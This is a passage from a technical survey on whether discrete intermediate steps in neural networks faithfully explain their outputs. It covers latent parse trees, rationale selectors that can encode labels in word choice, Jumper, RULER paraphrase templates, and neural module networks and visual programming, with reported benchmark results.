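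*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern on ten tasks, including topic classification, translation and paraphrasing. Balanced, left-branching or right-branching trees matched or beat a parser's trees on nearly all of them. On SNLI, with the preliminary network, every kind of tree scored between 82.6% and 82.9%. In translation, right-branching trees scored 23.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the parser's trees scored 22.2. Shi and colleagues explain these results by the number of merges between a word and the final vector. A balanced tree keeps this number similar for all words, which helps the gates learn which words matter. A right-branching tree keeps the first words of a sentence close to the top, and a model that writes its output from left to right needs those words first.

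These experiments trained a new model for each kind of tree. They show that the task can be learned with almost any tree, but not that a trained model would give the same answers if someone replaced its trees.

Trivial trees do worse when the task concerns grammar. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines language models that write a sentence together with its brackets. Models using left- or right-branching brackets predicted text less well than those using real parse trees, and did much worse on tests of grammatical generalisation.

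### ListOps, a task that needs the tree

A model may build poor trees because the task does not reward good ones or because the model cannot learn them. Nangia and Bowman (2018) separated these explanations with *ListOps*, an artificial task in which the correct tree is known and useful. The input is a nested calculation such as `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]`. The inner list gives 4, so the answer is the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0, which is 9. The other operations are the median and the last digit of the sum. A model that follows the correct tree only has to remember one partly processed list at each merge, whereas a model that reads from left to right has to remember every open list, and there can be many because the expressions are deeply nested.

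A Tree-LSTM given the correct trees answered 98.7% of the questions correctly, and an ordinary LSTM with eight times as many dimensions answered 74.4%. The latent tree models did worse than both: RL-SPINN reached 64.8% and ST-Gumbel 61.0%. Their self-agreement was 30.8 and 32.3, barely above the 30.1 of random trees. Over four runs, RL-SPINN's F1 against the correct trees ranged from 18.5 to 71.1. Some correct answers came from wrong trees, much like the spurious programs for table questions. In one case, RL-SPINN wrongly grouped three operators at the start of an expression, but the answer was still right because all three were sums.

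Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, traced the failure to training. The composition function receives a much less noisy gradient than the parser, so it learns faster and adapts to whatever trees the parser happens to build early on. Other trees then produce more errors, even if they are correct, and the parser stops exploring. Havrylov and colleagues made three changes:

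- They gave the parser its own parameters. In ST-Gumbel the scores come from the composition function's output, so neither can change without the other.
- They used REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each expression, namely the result of the tree that the parser currently prefers. Long expressions, which are harder, then no longer count against every choice made on them.
- They limited how far one update could change the probability of a tree, and made several updates on each batch.

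The average accuracy of five runs rose to 99.2%, and the worst run reached 98.2%. The average was 64.0% without the limit on updates and 64.7% with shared parameters. The model also lost little accuracy on expressions of up to 1,000 symbols, although the training expressions had at most 130. These results are strong but indirect evidence that the model had found the correct trees, since Nangia and Bowman know of no very different strategy that works well.

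Ordered Memory, another design, solves the task too. Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe (2023), in *NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge Ordered Memory Baselines*, reproduced its result with 99.93% accuracy. But when they cut the training set from 90,000 expressions to 20,000, Ordered Memory fell to 61%, and the best version of Havrylov and colleagues' model reached 59%.

Latent tree models can therefore learn correct trees from answers alone when the task requires them, but natural language inference apparently doesn't. When Havrylov and colleagues trained the same model on inference, it got 70.7% on MultiNLI, better than ST-Gumbel, but its trees were mostly nearly balanced. Two of their four MultiNLI models collapsed to left-branching trees.

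### Imitating a language model

Li, Mou and Keller (2019) replied in *An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing* that inference can still improve a tree if training starts from a good one. Liu and colleagues later presented this parser as an example of their approach, and it uses the same method as their table reader.

The teacher is a continuous network called PRPN, which learns to predict the next word of a text. It assigns each gap between neighbouring words a syntactic distance, which estimates the height of the smallest constituent that contains both words. An external procedure builds a tree by splitting the sentence at the largest distance and then splitting the parts in the same way. Li and colleagues first trained ST-Gumbel to copy PRPN's merges one by one, then refined it on natural language inference with no trees to copy. The table gives F1 against the Stanford Parser's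 trees for MultiNLI sentences, averaged over runs.

| Trees | With punctuation | Without punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 18.5 | 58.5 |
| Balanced | 22.0 | 39.5 |
| ST-Gumbel, task only | 21.9 | 36.4 |
| PRPN | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| Imitation | 52.0 | 45.9 |
| Imitation, then task | 53.7 | 53.3 |

With punctuation, F1 rose from 21.9 to 53.7. Imitation contributed 30.1 of those 31.8 points, and the classification task contributed 1.7. Most of the knowledge in the final trees therefore came from predicting words, and training on classification from a random start could not have supplied it.

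Part of it also came from a hand-written rule. After each split, PRPN's procedure separates the first word of the right-hand part, whatever the distances are. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (2019) calculates that if the distances are in random order, the procedure groups the last few words of a sentence twice as often as the same number of words at the start. This bias suits English, in which constituents tend to branch to the right.

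Without punctuation, strictly right-branching trees beat every learned model. The telescope sentence shows why punctuation matters so much. Its first reading is a right-branching tree, so the trivial strategy of always branching right finds all five constituents. If the sentence ends with a full stop, a right-branching tree groups the stop with "telescope", so every larger group includes it too. None of the five constituents then matches, although the grouping of the words has not changed.

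Refinement helped more without punctuation, where it added 7.4 points. Agreement with right-branching trees rose by only 2.7 points, so a drift towards that shape probably explains only part of the gain. But Li and colleagues also used the F score to decide when to stop training, so the reference trees influenced which version of each model was kept. No gradient came from those trees, but this still departs from training on final answers alone. It may also exaggerate the benefit of refinement. If the trees change at random and training stops when the score is high, some random changes will be counted as improvement. That could matter for a gain of 1.7 points but is less likely to explain one of 7.4.

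With punctuation included, self-agreement rose from 56.8 for ST-Gumbel to 70.8 after imitation, then fell to 67.4 after refinement, so training on the task made the trees slightly less consistent. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, from 69.9% for the model trained on the task alone to 69.2% for the one with far better trees. Li and colleagues accept that inference depends little on syntax. They suggest that the task has many good solutions, including the correct trees, and that training reaches the correct trees only if it starts close to them.

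### Newer parsers and different random starts

Most recent work drops the classification task and learns a grammar from text. Each rule in such a grammar splits one unnamed symbol into two others and has a probability. Training makes the sentences in a corpus more probable. An efficient algorithm sums over all possible trees, so the model doesn't need to sample any. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 64.6 on the Penn Treebank for a grammar of this kind, and 68.1 when training also uses paraphrases written by a language model. Right-branching trees score 39.5 in the same set-up, which leaves out punctuation.

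The new grammar is stable, with a standard deviation of about half a point over five runs. Its closest predecessor varied by 4.3 points when Yamaki and colleagues retrained it. The two models also learned different grammars that fitted unseen text equally well, so fitting the text does not determine a single structure. In *Probability Distribution Collapse*, Park and Kim (2025) found that many symbols in an earlier model had nearly the same rules. One pair shared 71% of the rules that made up most of the probability, so it would be a mistake to read those symbols as two grammatical categories.

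Imitation helps here as well. When Park and Kim guided an earlier grammar with trees from three other unsupervised parsers, its F1 was 68.3, compared with a published average of 52.3 without such guidance. The standard deviation fell from 2.3 to 0.2. With the treebank's own trees as guidance, F1 was 72.6.

Language models that build trees as they process text are less stable. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) trained three designs three times each on about 100 million tokens of English. Within a run, the trees changed little after the first 50,000 training steps, but different runs of the same design produced different trees. For the design that performed most evenly across the tests, the F1 between its trees and left-branching trees was 16.4, 29.9 and 39.8 in the three runs. An ordinary transformer without trees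 scored higher than all three designs on a broad test of English grammar.

*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) reports the widest spread in results between training runs. Its model merges neighbours until the sentence is a single vector, then reconstructs the words from that vector. Kemal and Lieck trained 96 copies on the same sentences from an artificial grammar with 19 words, changing only the random start. Across the copies, the share of new sentences given a grammatically valid tree ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. For right-branching trees, the share was 0.42.

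In this experiment, copies whose trees often matched those of the others also tended to produce valid trees, with a rank correlation of 0.86, because failed copies failed in different ways. Kemal and Lieck used agreement to select eight of every 24 copies without looking at correct trees. They then combined the constituents from the selected copies' trees and trained a new model on the result. The new model's average validity was 0.93. Agreement does not guarantee valid trees, however, since RL-SPINN's runs agreed almost perfectly on a trivial answer.

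### Whether a treebank is the right reference

A treebank follows one set of conventions. Its constituents often have more than two parts, so a model that builds only binary trees cannot score above 84.3 in Yamaki and colleagues' evaluation, however good its analysis is. Li and colleagues compared their models with another parser's output, which contains errors, rather than with human annotations. Havrylov and colleagues add that linguists drew the treebank's trees for purposes other than the tasks the networks are trained on.

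Ambiguity lowers scores further. In Kemal and Lieck's grammar, 63% of the distinct sentences have more than one valid tree. Their final models had an average F1 of 0.78 against the tree that had generated each sentence, but 0.98 against the closest valid tree, so most of the apparent errors were other valid trees. Nobody can list every valid tree for ordinary English, so researchers cannot make this correction for the Penn Treebank.

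ST-Gumbel's trees would probably do poorly even against a more lenient reference. Williams and colleagues applied tests of constituency that do not depend on one treebank's conventions, such as whether a group of words can stand alone as an answer. For example, "with horror" can answer "How did the students react?", but "the students acted with" cannot answer any question.

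## Selected evidence and rewriting rules for text

In a select-then-predict model, the discrete step determines which words reach the classifier, whereas a latent parse tree passes on every word and changes only the order in which the network merges them. One network, the selector, keeps some of the words, and a second network, the predictor, computes the answer from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and tested it on beer reviews. If their model gives a beer five stars for its looks, it should also display a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Researchers call the displayed words a rationale.

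### Short selections that suffice

The selector reads the whole text $x$ and sets a bit $z_t$ for each word, 1 to keep it and 0 to drop it. The training data contain the correct rating $y$ but no marks on the words. If $\hat y(z, x)$ is the predictor's rating from the kept words, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \hat y(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

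The first term is the error in the predicted rating. The second penalizes each word kept, and the third penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping words, which discourages fragments. In the beer experiments, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$, so the penalty for keeping six neighbouring words in the middle of a review was $10\lambda_1$, while the penalty for six isolated words was $30\lambda_1$. Lei and colleagues trained the selector with a form of REINFORCE.

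The researchers tested the method on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. The model for appearance kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A network that picked words by attention weight reached 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate. A beer that looks good usually gets a good rating for smell too, so the researchers trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged more than usual.

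These scores show that the selector found the right sentences without labels, but not that the kept words justify the rating. Any word from the right sentence counts as correct, so in the phrase about the ruby color, "a" counts as much as "pleasant".

### A label hidden in the choice of words

Consider two short reviews, the first positive and the second negative:

- The head is thick and leaves a fine lace on the glass.
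- The body is thin and has a muddy look.

Suppose the selector classifies each full review as positive or negative, then keeps only "the" from positive reviews and only "a" from negative ones. The predictor learns that "the" means positive and "a" means negative. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor is always right, but the only explanation a reader gets for the first review's positive label is the word "the". The penalties don't prevent this, because the penalty for a single word is at most $5\lambda_1$, half that for the six-word phrase.

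This model has no direct path, and its answer depends on the displayed step, since replacing "the" with "a" reverses it. But the displayed step is only another way of writing the answer. Renaming the symbols repaired the swapped animal classifier. Here the correct names would be "positive" and "negative", and the reasons for the choice would still be inside the selector, an opaque network with access to the whole text. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the usual training as ensuring that the selector picks words indicative of the correct class. This is true only in the sense that "the" indicates a class once training has made it a code shared by the two networks.

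Selected words can look like a sensible explanation even if they were not the basis for the verdict. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model in which an ordinary classifier judges the whole text, and a selector then keeps the three most positive words if the verdict was positive and the three most negative if it was not. Most readers would accept those words as an explanation, although the classifier had already reached its verdict and may have relied on other words.

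*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an example where this would matter. A film review mentions Iran and expresses disappointment that the film is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews and classifies this one as negative for that reason, but the word it passes on is "disappointed", perhaps because training rewarded it for selecting words as people do. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the classification. Someone shown only "disappointed" would probably think the model had innocently misread the reviewer's disappointment, and would miss the prejudice.

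### Signs of hidden labels in trained models

Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, named this failure degeneration and looked for it in the original design. They trained the model to predict whether a beer's rating was above the midpoint from comments on its appearance. The model tended to select color words. For example, it kept only "dark-brown/black color" from a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read everything. The researchers suspect that the two networks had divided the color words into a positive and a negative group. That would explain why the model did poorly on new reviews, though some colors may really go with better ratings.

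Clearer evidence came from training a separate classifier on the words the selector discarded. If a selection contains the real evidence for the label, the remaining words should predict the label poorly. The table shows results on a balanced set of reviews, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Each selector kept about eight words per review.

| Selector | Accuracy from kept words (%) | Accuracy from discarded words (%) |
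|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Original design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Original, with penalty on discarded evidence | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label first, with penalty on discarded evidence | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The label-first selector predicts the answer from the full text, then chooses words using that prediction as an extra input. Its predictor almost matched a classifier that read everything (87.1%). But the discarded words were more informative than those left over from a random selection, so the kept words must have conveyed the label through something other than their ordinary content. For one negative review, it selected a full stop followed by "looks", and "no" twice.

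Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether a model's decision can be predicted from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words themselves. For the original design, a classifier given only this pattern predicted the decision correctly in 59.7% of cases on sentences from film reviews, where chance is 50%, and in 41.4% on news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%. On news articles, counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words also predicted the decision somewhat better when taken from the selection than from the full text (46.8% against 41.4%). Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor used these signals. Some of the correlation may also have a harmless explanation, for instance if critics tend to put praise and blame in different places.

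Zheng and colleagues tested how stable selections are by replacing one word in a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "piece" with "slice", and keeping the cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. The selection still changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the first model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. People therefore could not predict what the selector would keep, though this instability does not prove that there is a code.

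A code can arise even when the selector isn't trained to help the predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a 2025 paper on spurious correlations in clean datasets, removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so the selector picked what amounted to noise. The predictor still reached very high accuracy on the training task. The noise depends on the text, so it can differ between positive and negative examples, and the predictor can learn the difference. For example, if selections from positive reviews happen to include a full stop more often, the predictor can treat a full stop as evidence that a review is positive.

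### Attempts to prevent the code

The penalty in the table comes from a third network, which tries to predict the label from the discarded words. Let $L_p$ be the predictor's error and $L_c$ the error of this third network. Yu and colleagues add to the selector's cost a multiple of

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0),$$

which disappears only when the discarded words give an error larger by at least the margin $h$. A selector that keeps only "the" pays heavily, because everything informative is among the discarded words. The penalty made the label-first selector much better. When it kept 10% of the words in longer reviews, the share from the sentences people had marked rose from 68.4% to 85.7%. But on the shorter reviews in the table, the discarded words still gave away the label 73.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues add that a selector could keep all the informative words to satisfy the third network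 and include its code word alongside them. The predictor could then ignore everything but the code word, and the display would look better than before.

A different approach limits how much of the input the selector receives at once. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) proves that training on final answers can recover the true intermediate marks if each mark depends only on a small window of the input and marks are very rare. In one of its tasks, the input is a noisy image of 100 by 100 pixels with a few digits arranged in a circle, and the answer lists the digits in order. The selector processes 17 by 17 pixels at a time, so it can't compute the whole answer and encode it in one mark. On this and two other artificial tasks, it located the marks with over 90% accuracy, up to a renaming of the digits.

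The proof also assumes that the marks do not overlap, that every kind of mark sometimes affects the answer, and that the appearance of a digit is independent of the arrangement. Reviews don't fit these assumptions well. A window containing "delicious" already suggests the whole answer, while "disappointed" means the opposite if there is a "not" outside the window.

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes a further chicken-and-egg problem with small selectors, which need a good predictor to learn from, while the predictor needs good selections. The paper trains a small model on the selections and predictions of a larger one, much as Li and colleagues' parser learned from a language model. This may make training easier, but if the larger model uses a code, the smaller one can copy that too. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025)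 reports that existing designs select poor rationales when developers build them from larger pretrained networks.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. Their predictor first classifies the full text, and a selector then searches for words that lead the same predictor to the same classification. This guarantees that the selected words support the classification, without reducing accuracy. But the original claim no longer holds, because the classification can depend on words outside the selection.

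Accuracy is a strong reason to give the predictor the full input. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) found that a classifier given only the rationale did significantly worse than one given the full report. For explanations written by a language model, its pipeline gives the classifier both the report and the explanation, so the classifier can predict directly from the report. With Llama-3.1, this pipeline scored 0.812 on macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes), compared with 0.779 when one model wrote the explanation and the prediction together.

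### Jumper and the moment of decision

Jumper reads a text one piece at a time and may commit to a label once. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *JUMPER*, and the later overview by Liu and colleagues presents the moment of commitment as an intermediate step that locates the evidence. The model splits a paragraph at punctuation marks and turns piece $t$ into a vector $c_t$. A recurrent network then updates its state,

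$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(h_{t-1}, c_t),$$

and a further layer uses $c_t$ and $h_t$ to choose an action $a_t$, which is either a label or "None". The displayed state $s_t$ starts as "None" and follows a fixed rule:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} s_{t-1} & \text{if } s_{t-1} \neq \text{None},\\ a_t & \text{if } s_{t-1} = \text{None}. \end{cases}$$

The state after the last piece is the answer. REINFORCE trains the model with a reward for a correct answer plus 0.05 for each step it waits. Without this bonus, the model would make far too many early decisions at the start of training, because with two labels and "None" equally likely, it has a two-thirds chance of committing at the first piece. Waiting too long is also risky, because the model has no signal that the text is about to end and may still be at "None" when it does.

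Jumper was about as accurate as ordinary networks and left 33–41% of the text unread. To check when it made its decision, the researchers marked the sentence that gives the severity of the injury in 400 Chinese texts about workplace injuries. Jumper classified 389 of the texts correctly, and in all 389 it made its decision at the marked sentence.

The same network with ordinary training did almost as well. Liu and colleagues applied its classifier after every piece and took the first label other than "None" as its decision. It classified 384 texts correctly, and made 377 of these decisions at the marked sentence. The network therefore had most of the ability to locate the evidence without the special rule, at least on a task where one sentence usually contains the answer.

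When the evidence is spread out, the position is less informative, because $h_t$ carries information from everything read so far. Take a review that begins "I expected to hate this film" and continues "I was wrong". Jumper may commit to "positive" at the second sentence, which doesn't express an opinion of the film on its own. A reader who takes that sentence as the whole evidence will misunderstand the decision. The model may also have had enough evidence earlier but delayed its decision because of the bonus. The position does establish that no later sentence affected the answer, which narrows the search for evidence to the text up to that point, but how the model used that text remains hidden in the vectors.

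### RULER and the second copy of the sentence

RULER, the method Liu, Lei and colleagues present in *Abstract Rule Learning for Paraphrase Generation*, learns templates for rewording questions. One template turns "what makes $z$ happen" into "what could be the reason of $z$", where $z$ stands for any words. RULER finds templates using a network trained on pairs of questions with the same meaning. For each word of the second question, the network either keeps the word or replaces it with a placeholder. A template gets a high reward if it fits at least 16 training questions and its output usually makes the known paraphrase easier for a separate generator to predict.

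For a new question $x$, RULER picks the matching template $r$ with the highest reward and applies it. The final paraphrase is

$$\hat y = G\big(x,\ r(x)\big),$$

where $G$ is a neural generator. Because of the direct path through the first argument, the generator can follow the template, alter its output or ignore it.

The paper's examples include all but the last of these. For "What is Taylor Swift's nationality", the output is what the template produces, "What nationality is Taylor Swift". For a question about volcanic eruptions, the template gives "what could be the reason of volcanic eruption", but the generator writes "what is the primary reason". The template accounts for the general form but not for "primary". A long question about whether wild animals suffer when predators hunt them matches no template, so its paraphrase has no displayed step.

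Liu and colleagues also tested their system without the templates. Their main score, iBLEU, rises with overlap with human paraphrases and falls with overlap with the original question. On Quora questions, the full system scored 5.86. The same trained generator scored 5.69 when it received no template output for new questions, and a generator trained without templates scored 5.48. More than half of the small gain therefore came from training with the templates and remained when they were absent. Some paraphrases may still depend heavily on their template, because the average score doesn't show how many individual paraphrases changed.

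A displayed template explains a paraphrase only as far as the two texts agree, and even then the generator might have written the same words without the template. Where they agree, the template can make an error easy to understand. For example, one user asked how to become an investment banker and what investment bankers do, but RULER returned only "What is the best way to be an investment banker". The right-hand side of the matching template has no place for the second question, so readers can see where it was lost.

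## Networks assembled from small modules

People can read the programs for table questions because programmers wrote the code behind every operator. Nobody can write exact code for finding the dogs in a photograph, so the operators in a program about photographs need to be neural networks. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) proposed such a design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. A parser turns the question into a program, which determines how small networks, called modules, fit together to compute the answer. The program is discrete, but the modules pass soft scores to one another, and training alone determines what each module does.

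### "All the dogs are black"

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied module networks on NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

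An object detector first proposes 36 boxes per image that may contain objects. The program then runs from the inside out:

1. `find[dogs]` gives each box a probability of containing a dog.
2. `filter[black]` takes these probabilities and should keep only those of black dogs high.
3. `count` turns each set of probabilities into a number.
4. `equal` compares the two numbers.

If there are two dogs and only one is black, the counts should be 2 and 1, so the sentence is false. A reader could point to the dog that makes it false.

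This reading assumes that the modules do what their names suggest. Andreas and colleagues stress that the names are only a convenience for the designers. Before training, a module labelled "cat" does not recognise cats, nor does one labelled "and" compute an intersection. Because many programs share each module, the designers expect it to learn a single meaning that works in all of them. On an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, their network answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. The modules also behaved as expected in the examples the researchers inspected.

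For real photographs, Andreas and colleagues added a second network that reads only the question and contributes to the final answer. It can guess, for instance, that a bear is brown. The modules alone scored 42.7%, the question-only network 48.8%, and the combination 54.8%. The second network is a direct path from the question to the answer, so the program cannot fully explain what the combined system does.

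### Modules compared with human annotations

Subramanian and colleagues were the first to systematically measure module-wise faithfulness, their term for whether modules do the jobs they are named for. They supplied correct programs, so parsing errors could not affect the result. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should return. If a module gave a box a probability above 0.5, the box counted as correct when it overlapped enough with one of the experts' boxes. The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

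With the most flexible counting module, the network answered 71.2% of the test examples correctly, nearly matching the same underlying model without modules (71.7%). But its modules scored only 0.11 F1 against the annotations. The score is 0.39, with a ceiling of 0.92, when every use of a module counts separately. Pooling all the examples gives 0.11 again, and only about 7% of the boxes the modules selected were correct.

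One cause is that several steps collapse into one module. In an example with the dogs program, the network correctly answered "false", but `find[dogs]` missed one of the two dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that `find` was also doing the filtering, so it selected only black dogs. If `find` returned exactly the black dogs and every later module worked as named, the two counts would always be equal and the network would call every such sentence true. To answer correctly, the network must therefore recover the missing information elsewhere.

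The flexible counting module can do this. If $p_i$ is the probability of box $i$ and $v_i$ is a vector describing what the box shows, it computes

$$\text{count} = F_1\Big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(F_2\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)\Big)\Big),$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are small learned networks and LayerNorm rescales the numbers. Since it receives the visual content of the boxes, it can do some of the recognition itself. In one case `find` gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, yet `count` returned the correct number, three.

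Information also bypasses the program through the word vectors. The program passes only the word "dogs" to `find`, but the underlying model computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "dogs" can include information from the word "black". This is a form of leakage. In a sentence that mentioned eating, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating, a condition that the displayed program did not show.

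### Restricting what a module can do

Subramanian and colleagues tried to stop the counting module from compensating for errors in `find` and `filter`. Their simplest counting module adds up the probabilities, $\sum_i p_i$. It has no parameters and no access to the image, so a wrong count can only improve if `find` and `filter` improve. However, it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. A graph-based module with fewer than 300 parameters learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes, still without access to their contents.

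To isolate the word vectors, the researchers blanked out every word not meant for a module before computing that module's input. They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from another dataset, in which people had marked the objects. This pretraining directly supervises the intermediate steps. Concept bottleneck models rely more heavily on such supervision.

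| Version | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with annotations (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Adding up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Graph-based counting | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Graph-based, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Graph-based, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Graph-based, isolated words and pretrained modules | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The best version lost 2.5 points of accuracy and reached about half of the possible agreement. It used labelled objects, so it does not show that sensible steps emerge from final answers alone. Scores for individual objects also differed widely from the average. `find` scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.05 for safety pins. Some low scores probably reflect the annotations, since objects such as grass or water are hard to enclose in a box.

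### The same problem in text

For questions about written passages, Subramanian and colleagues used modules that spread probability over the words of the passage. In 215 questions from the DROP dataset, annotators marked the spans of text that each module should select. The score for a module is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j,$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the correct spans and $p_j$ is the probability of word $j$. Lower is better. If there are two correct spans, a module that gives each a probability of 0.4 scores about 1.8, and one that gives each 0.01 scores about 9.2.

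| Text model | Answer F1 | Module score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No program labels, with black-box module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program labels, without black-box module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some program labels | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some program labels and supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The black-box module, `extract-answer`, predicts the answer directly from the passage. It handles questions that the other modules cannot express, so performance rose. But whenever the parser selects it, the program is a single uninformative step and the other modules are not trained on that question. Training also leads the shared text encoder to do the reasoning internally, which makes the other modules less faithful even when the parser uses them.

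A program language that lacks a necessary step can also cause a collapse. Finding the longest touchdown in a football report should take two steps: finding the touchdowns, then picking the longest. Without a module for the second step, `find` has to do both. Subramanian and colleagues report that removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the score to 8.4, compared with 6.5 for the model with supervised outputs. But the model with all its modules and no supervised outputs scored 11.2, so this comparison does not clearly isolate the effect of the missing modules.

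The researchers tested whether networks with more faithful modules cope better with new combinations of steps. For images, the test programs were longer than those in training, used `filter` more often, or combined two modules never combined in training. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. For text, the researchers trained on questions about maximums and greater-than comparisons and tested on minimums and less-than comparisons, supplying the correct programs. Supervising the module outputs raised the answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithful outputs plausibly contributed to this gain, because a module that picks the smallest number needs the actual numbers from the previous step. But the supervision also gave the model extra training information, which may account for part of the gain.

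### Whether people can spot failures

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, asked people to use module outputs. Their network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. It blends the modules at each step instead of choosing one, although after training the blend was close to a single choice. Hu and colleagues compared it with MAC, a network that also works in several steps but has no separate modules.

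Participants saw the words and image regions the network attended to at each step, and rated from 1 to 4 how clear its reasoning was. In a second test, they did not see the final answer and had to judge whether it was correct. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Network | Clarity | Correct judgments (%) | Network's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with human-written layouts | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
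| Modules, trained on answers only | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

People found both module networks much clearer than MAC, but they spotted errors reliably better than chance only with the one trained on answers alone. Even that network's 95% interval overlaps with MAC's, so the experiment doesn't establish that modules helped people spot errors. People scored lowest with the network they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network learned to imitate human-written layouts while solving the task in some other way, which would make its steps plausible but not faithful.

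### Programs written by language models

Later systems no longer train the program writer and the modules together. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2023) introduced VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes a program after seeing a few examples. To find out whether a picture contains both ties and glasses, the program locates and counts the ties, does the same for the glasses, and returns "yes" if both counts are above zero. VisProg displays its intermediate results, which Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) works similarly, but its language model writes Python code.

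Ordinary code counts and compares, as with table questions, while pretrained vision networks do the recognition. Developers trained these networks separately, so the one that locates ties was not adjusted to fit the rest of the program. It therefore did not undergo the kind of joint training that caused `find` to do the work of `filter`.

A program may still rely mostly on one network that answers general questions about images. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) found that BLIP-2, one such network in ViperGPT, often outperformed the whole system or accounted for most of its performance. But ViperGPT kept about 84–87% of its performance without BLIP-2, so its other parts could largely make up for BLIP-2's absence.

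As with table questions, wrong programs can give correct answers. In *ViUniT*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a human check of 100 programs written by CodeLlama-7B, a small language model, that had correctly answered questions about photographs. A third of the programs were wrong, and they judged that 23 needed significant rewriting. Their remedy, similar to Pasupat and Liang's fictitious tables, is to generate new images with known answers and keep the program that passes the most tests. This cut the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%.

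The supplement to *ViUniT* also notes that published accuracies commonly include answers from an end-to-end network that is used when a program crashes. The program does not explain those answers.

Larger language models seem to make fewer programming errors. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets and found very few wrong programs. Most errors came from the vision networks. In one example, the question was whether a picture contained a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program correctly checked each object in turn, but for the laptop the vision network gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, so the final answer was wrong. A person who looks at the cropped image of the laptop can see this mistake, which would be much harder to locate in an end-to-end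 network. *CobraVPS* (2025) also reports that logically correct code does not always give the right answer.

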